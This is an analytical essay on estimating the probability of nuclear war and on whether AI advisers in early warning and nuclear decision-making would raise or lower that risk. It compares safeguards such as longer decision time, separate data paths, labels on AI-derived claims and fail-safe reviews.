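How far each event got is more informative than the number of events. Suppose ten out of 100 alarms pass the first check, one passes the second, and none passes the third. This is good evidence that the first check misses about 10%, but only rough evidence of the second check's miss rate and almost no evidence of the third's. The nuclear record is similar. Duty officers have resolved thousands of detections, a few detections have led to threat assessment conferences, and one false alarm is known to have reached a leader, if the usual account of 1995 is right.

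Engineers could have estimated the later steps in a Concorde accident from fires on other aircraft. There is no comparable set of cases in which leaders had to decide whether to fire nuclear weapons. Hellman suggests using war games and the failure of deterrence in 1914 instead, but players in a war game do not face real deaths, and no one in 1914 had nuclear weapons. He also suggests a figure of around 25% for the chance that B-59 would have fired its torpedo, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to. Two people are too few to establish a frequency, and the evidence that the captain gave the order is thin.

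*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects 60 historical incidents but does not turn them into a probability, because experts disagree about how close they came to nuclear war. This restraint seems right. Near misses show that the early safeguards fail fairly often and that later ones have held so far, but they give almost no measure of how reliable the last safeguard is, which is a frightened leader's judgement.

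### Correcting for survival

People can only study the wars they survived, which weakens the clean record since 1945 as evidence that the risk of nuclear war is low. A world with a yearly risk of 0.1% would get through 81 years without a nuclear war 92% of the time, compared with only 9% for a world with a yearly risk of 3%. Ordinarily, this would make the clean record about ten times as likely in the safer world. But if nuclear war never left any observers, anyone able to check would find a clean record in either world, so the record couldn't help them tell which one they were in.

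Scouras (2019) argues in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that nuclear war would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If nine in ten nuclear wars would leave people able to study them, the record still favours the safer world by more than nine to one. If only half would, the record still favours it by about six to one.

One can also argue for making no correction. A safer world is more likely to contain people in 2026, so the fact that anyone is alive is some evidence of safety. Philosophers have not settled which way of reasoning is right, but the choice matters less for nuclear war than for a disaster certain to kill everyone. The small number of years on record is a bigger limitation.

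### Small probabilities of vast harm

Expected harm is probability multiplied by harm, so a rare disaster can outweigh common ones. Hellman uses this reasoning to compare nuclear terrorism with nuclear war. If a terrorist attack would kill at most 100,000 people and a full-scale war more than a billion, terrorism is the greater risk only if it is at least 10,000 times more likely. In the basic model with shared weaknesses, if one failure in ten led to a war that killed 100 million people, the expected toll would be 5,000 deaths a year, although nearly every year would have no deaths.

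This reasoning becomes suspect when the probabilities are extremely small. Anyone can invent a story with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everybody, and a government that set policy by expected deaths alone could be steered by whoever told the worst story. Small calculated probabilities are also fragile, because doubt about the model can matter far more than the figure it produces. If there is even a 10% chance that the model with shared weaknesses is the right one, the expected yearly rate is about 50 times the one-in-a-million figure for independent checks.

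The published estimates of the risk range from 0.05% to 1% a year, however, and engineers would normally try to reduce a risk that large. By Hellman's figures, designers of modern nuclear power plants aim for a catastrophic failure rate of at most 0.0001% a year. The US Army's proposed limits for accidental nuclear explosions came from a similar comparison. According to Hellman's analysis of a 1957 report, a study had counted major American catastrophes over 50 years and inferred that the country could survive more at the same rate. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman extended that criterion to full-scale nuclear war and got an acceptable risk of about 0.0005% a year. He says the criterion is open to question, but even the superforecasters' figure is about 100 times higher than that.

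An estimate of expected harm also has to include the risks a safeguard might increase. Hellman notes that people who accept the present risk often fear that proposed changes would increase it. Suppose a mandatory delay cut the yearly chance of a mistaken launch by 0.01 percentage points but weakened deterrence enough to raise the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by 0.02 points. If the two wars would be equally deadly, the delay would increase expected deaths.

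## Whether AI advice would raise or lower the risk, and which safeguards matter

Like a mandatory delay, an AI planner could prevent some disasters and cause others. Its error rate alone can't show whether it makes nuclear war more likely, because officers without it make errors too. Most writers on the subject are pessimistic. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports that an internet search for works published since 2022 found several hundred, most of them negative. The search left out the views of the US military and work on verifying arms control, both of which are likely to include optimists.

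Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI, if properly used, could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation. The case for AI advice depends on four claims: people make mistakes under stress, software that combines data can catch false alarms, faster analysis gives leaders more time, and leaders will use that time to wait.

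### People also make mistakes

There is plenty of evidence that people make mistakes under stress. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread a display that was correct, and Savitsky apparently mistook a signal for an attack. A program does not panic, and it can run the same checks at any hour. Depp and Scharre credit machines with speed and precision, and people with a better grasp of context.

An AI planner only gives advice, and a frightened person still has to decide. Slovic and Lin warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that current systems could amplify people's blind spots and overwhelm them with information. Handing routine work to a machine also leaves people with the job of monitoring it, which they do badly. Depp and Scharre think it unrealistic to expect someone to watch passively for hours, then suddenly spot a mistake and take over.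 They cite the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which pilots and automation interacted disastrously.

To see how the help and the harm might balance, suppose officers working alone would believe one serious false alarm in 100. When an AI planner correctly called the alarm false, they would believe one in 500. When it wrongly endorsed the alarm, they would believe it half the time, roughly as often as participants in Holbrook's drone experiment deferred to the robot.

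If the planner endorses 1% of false alarms, the officers believe about 0.7% of them, which is fewer than they would believe without it. If it endorses 2%, they believe about 1.2%, which is more than they would believe without it. The break-even point is about 1.6%. By the rule of three, roughly 190 independent trials in which the planner endorsed no false alarms would show that its rate was below that. Running that many tests is practical, but they would have to resemble real false alarms, including ones in a crisis.

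### Catching false alarms

Software can look for false alarms in several ways. Agahi explains that Northrop Grumman's program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment. A warning centre could use all of these methods, although some past faults needed only a simpler check. After a fault in June 1980, NORAD guarded against a repeat by comparing its outgoing messages with the data behind them.

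The main difficulty is the shortage of training examples. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there is no training data for fighting nuclear wars. Developers would therefore have to train a warning program on simulated attacks, which increases the risk of a hidden flaw, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The shortage matters less for recognising a missile than for recognising an attack, because armed forces have recorded many test launches. Agahi adds that deciding whether a launch is a real threat requires political and military context that an AI system may lack.

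More software also gives an enemy more to attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, cites wargames in which some teams learned of a weakness they could hack in their opponent's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the teams with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

Much of the promise here lies in narrow programs that classify sensor readings. Such a program can report an 80% chance that an object is a missile, but it can't write a persuasive argument for striking first. A state could adopt it without using a language model in its warning centre. Good results from a classifier would be weak evidence that an AI planner gives sound advice.

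### Faster analysis and the decision to wait

AI could give leaders more time by quickly processing large volumes of satellite, radar and intercepted data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. In the earlier example of a 30-day crisis, officers took two minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and there was an 8% chance that at least one alarm would outlast a ten-minute deadline. If AI cut the average to 1.5 minutes, that chance would fall to 1.6%. Halving the number of alarms instead would lower it only to about 4%.

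The gain disappears if leaders also shorten the deadline. With an average of 1.5 minutes and a deadline of 7.5, the chance is again 8%, because in this model the chance that an alarm outlasts the deadline depends only on the ratio between the two times. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) describes many of the risks and benefits as heavily interconnected, and speed is a clear example.

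There are reasons to expect leaders to wait. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that many frightening predictions assume states will act against their own interests. Leaders usually want to keep control of escalation, and armed forces want equipment that works. Yeltsin's reported patience in 1995 fits this view.

However, armed forces are buying AI partly to act sooner. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) notes that the Pentagon wants AI to provide a "decision advantage" in a crisis or war. If AI also speeds up conventional fighting, a government may fear losing before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to fire.

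*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that the outcome will depend mainly on how confident states are that enough of their forces would survive an attack to retaliate. A confident state has little reason to take dangerous risks with AI. AI could therefore cause harm without offering any advice, because drones and sensors that track submarines and mobile missiles could make a rival less confident and leave it thinking it has less time to act.

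Of the four claims, the one about waiting has the least evidence behind it, and the benefit of faster analysis depends on it.

### Depp and Scharre's argument two years later

Depp and Scharre's optimism in 2024 was conditional. They wanted the Pentagon to explain which actions its promise of human involvement covered, including whether an officer could simply give the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack or whether someone would first have to understand the data and reach a judgement. They also asked how much of the raw data operators should review.

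In June 2026 Scharre and Depp reviewed what had happened since they raised their questions in 2024. AI was by then being used in the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They saw modest progress on human control, including China's 2024 agreement with the United States, which they considered a valuable first step. Their 2024 questions remain open despite the public commitments made so far.

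Even the status of the American promise is unclear. It appears in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of nuclear policy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026), the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators in March that he planned no new review because the 2018 one was sufficient. His statement did not withdraw the promise, but the review he endorsed is older than the one that contains it.

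### The case for automating retaliation

A small minority would give AI much more than an advisory role. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to respond. They quoted a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them.

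Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and order the launch. The proposal is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin warned that AI was "no panacea", that nobody could train a system through repeated nuclear wars, and that their main concern was the shrinking decision time. They also considered three alternatives:

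- building forces that could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate
- striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent
- putting the adversary under equal time pressure, in the hope of forcing arms control talks

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Depp and Scharre also prefer to strengthen the retaliatory forces. This seems the better answer, since a president who is sure that the submarines can retaliate does not need to respond within six minutes. Automated launch would leave nobody to reject an erratic recommendation.

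The Soviet Perimeter system, the usual precedent, worked differently. In most accounts, officials had to switch it on, probably during a crisis. A network of radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors then monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected one, the system tried to contact the leadership. If nobody answered within a set time, it gave launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker. Russian officials called the system combat ready in 2011 and said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

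Perimeter offers some support for the optimists because it was meant to let Soviet leaders wait when a warning was uncertain, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. It also relied on detecting explosions, which are much harder to mistake than missiles in flight. Lowther and McGiffin's system would have to assess an attack while it was still incoming, so it would be more vulnerable to false alarms like those of 1979 and 1983.

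However, an accidental nuclear explosion that also cut communications could have met both of Perimeter's conditions, leaving the officer in the bunker as the last person who could stop a launch.

### Whether automated threats are more credible

Some states might automate nuclear launch to win a dispute, because a suicidal threat could be believable if a machine will carry it out whatever the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he threatens nuclear retaliation and keeps the decision for himself, while in another an AI system will launch automatically if it detects such an attack.

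In a 2023 experiment, 800 members of the British public read about either an automated Russian nuclear threat or Putin's own threat. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and they also thought accidental nuclear use more likely, by about 13 points. Of this group, 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11% of the other group.

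For a harder test, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, and surveyed about 1,060 more people. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

Schwartz and Horowitz then surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament, who responded differently. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, and did not think automation made an accident significantly more likely. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. The researchers suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought backing down was easier to justify when the threat was automated.

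*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises these results as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This overstates the agreement between the groups, since the MPs did not find automated threats more credible. MPs answering a survey also don't face the consequences of a real crisis. The results still suggest that a reckless government could be tempted to automate its threats, though Schwartz and Horowitz stress that no state should.

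This temptation is little reason to tolerate an erratic adviser. In the experiment, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Russia had switched the system on, and the automated version took the decision away from people. An AI planner does not bind its owner in this way if officers can reject its advice.

### Comparing the safeguards

The right safeguard depends on the failure it is meant to prevent. A measure that works well against occasional erratic answers may do nothing about a consistent bias or a misunderstanding between governments.

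| Safeguard | Failure it could stop | Main cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping generative models out of the warning chain | A fluent but false report of an attack | Loses a tool that can combine many kinds of evidence | No nuclear-armed state has announced a ban |
| Separate data paths for AI and human judgements | One fault misleading both the AI and the people checking it | More equipment, staff and training | Established for US sensors; a proposal for AI |
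| Labels on claims that came from AI | An AI error that looks like an analyst's finding | Extra work, and readers may ignore the labels | A proposal |
| Repeated-run testing before use | Frequent erratic answers and steady biases | Many realistic scenarios, and new tests for each version | Common in research; no public requirement for nuclear use |
| Reversible alert steps that the adversary can't see | A precaution that looks like preparation for an attack | Less protection for forces, and a weaker signal of resolve | Some precedents, but no public rule for AI advice |
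| Longer decision time | A launch on a warning that more time would disprove | Some missiles and leaders might not survive a real attack | US policy allows waiting but keeps launch under attack |
| Direct lines between capitals | A misunderstood accident or precaution | Little money, but the other side may not answer or believe the call | In use between several rivals |
| Fail-safe reviews | Known weaknesses that nobody has fixed | Time, access to secrets and embarrassment | The United States finished one in 2024 |

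Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, comes close to recommending that generative models be kept out of nuclear command and control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he called language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He said there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Models have improved since then. The head of STRATCOM has described AI as integral to the command's work, but has not said publicly which kinds of AI it uses or for what.

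A ban would be hard to define. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many others feed information to them. A language model outside the warning centre could still write the intelligence report that leads the centre's commander to take an alarm seriously. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they are reading, so he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

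Such labels might have prompted somebody to check the report on the Chinese ship much earlier, but they would not be enough by themselves. The doctors in Qazi's trial knew the recommendations they received came from ChatGPT, and planted errors still lowered their scores. A label is most useful if it leads the reader to the original evidence.

The wording of a claim also matters. Depp and Scharre give the example of software that detects a missile being fuelled. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that the evidence may not support.

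Separate data paths would give that analyst other data to check, as they did for the officers of 1979 and 1980. Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of a "dual algorithm" rule, under which two AI systems with different designs and training data would check each other. This could catch a fault in one program, but two programs that read the same bad sensor data could both be wrong. The rule would work better as an addition to direct human access to the data than as a replacement for it.

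Researchers already run models repeatedly to find rare wild answers, and the safety case that Matlin proposes could include such runs. Testers should also reword each question, add deadlines and change the stated objectives, since such changes greatly altered the models' behaviour in the experiments. Even these tests can cover only situations that somebody has thought of. Taking a majority vote among the model's answers once it is in use is a weaker substitute for testing, because it strengthens any consistent bias.

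### Slowing the response

The remaining crisis measures are meant to limit the harm when bad advice gets through. The officers in the earlier example rejected a strike but alarmed the adversary by dispersing their bombers. If they had instead recalled crews to base and checked communications, the adversary might have seen nothing, and they could have cancelled the order an hour later. However, a hidden precaution may look worse than an open one if the adversary discovers it. Bombers that were not dispersed would also be more vulnerable if the attack were real.

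Longer decision time helps against the widest range of errors, whether the fault is in a sensor, a model or an officer's judgement. Kimball proposes that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Delay has serious consequences if a real attack comes. Lowther and McGiffin list the deaths of many Americans, the possible loss of the leadership and damage to the arsenal. But many of those deaths would occur even if the president launched at once, because retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight. The main strategic consequence is the loss of weapons and command posts that can't survive a first strike, which matters less for a country with submarines at sea and reliable ways to reach them.

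Direct lines are the most widely adopted of these measures. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after messages had moved slowly between them during the Cuban missile crisis. The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but China refused an American call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A direct line also doesn't make a strange explanation believable. A government that might have to blame an AI planner for dispersing its forces would do better to explain in peacetime how it uses such systems.

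Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits, and wants governments to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. These are still proposals, and nuclear states have so far accepted little beyond the general principle of human control.

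### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without permission. Typical remedies include coded locks, physical safety switches and the rule that no one person can launch a weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) points out in *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* that a government can carry out a review without negotiating with anyone.

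The United States has done two large fail-safe reviews. In the early 1990s, Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led a review of nuclear command and control. It identified improvements that the government later made, according to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*. In the defense act for fiscal year 2022, Congress required another review, covering the weapons, the warning systems, and nuclear command, control and communications. It aimed in part to prevent nuclear use because of a false warning. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress.

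Other countries are at an earlier stage. In February 2023 a group of senior European, Russian and American figures called on every nuclear-armed state to review its systems. Campaigners have since held workshops with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom, according to APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. The workshops produced agreed summaries, but a workshop with outside experts falls far short of a review by an official team with access to secret systems.

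Reviewers would also have to change their methods for AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Neither assumption is safe for a language model whose answers change with the wording of a question. In a useful review, they would identify every way a model's output could reach a nuclear decision, including through intelligence reports and conventional war plans, and put false AI assessments into exercises to see who stopped them. They would also need to repeat the review often, since many of the models now available did not exist when the American review ended.
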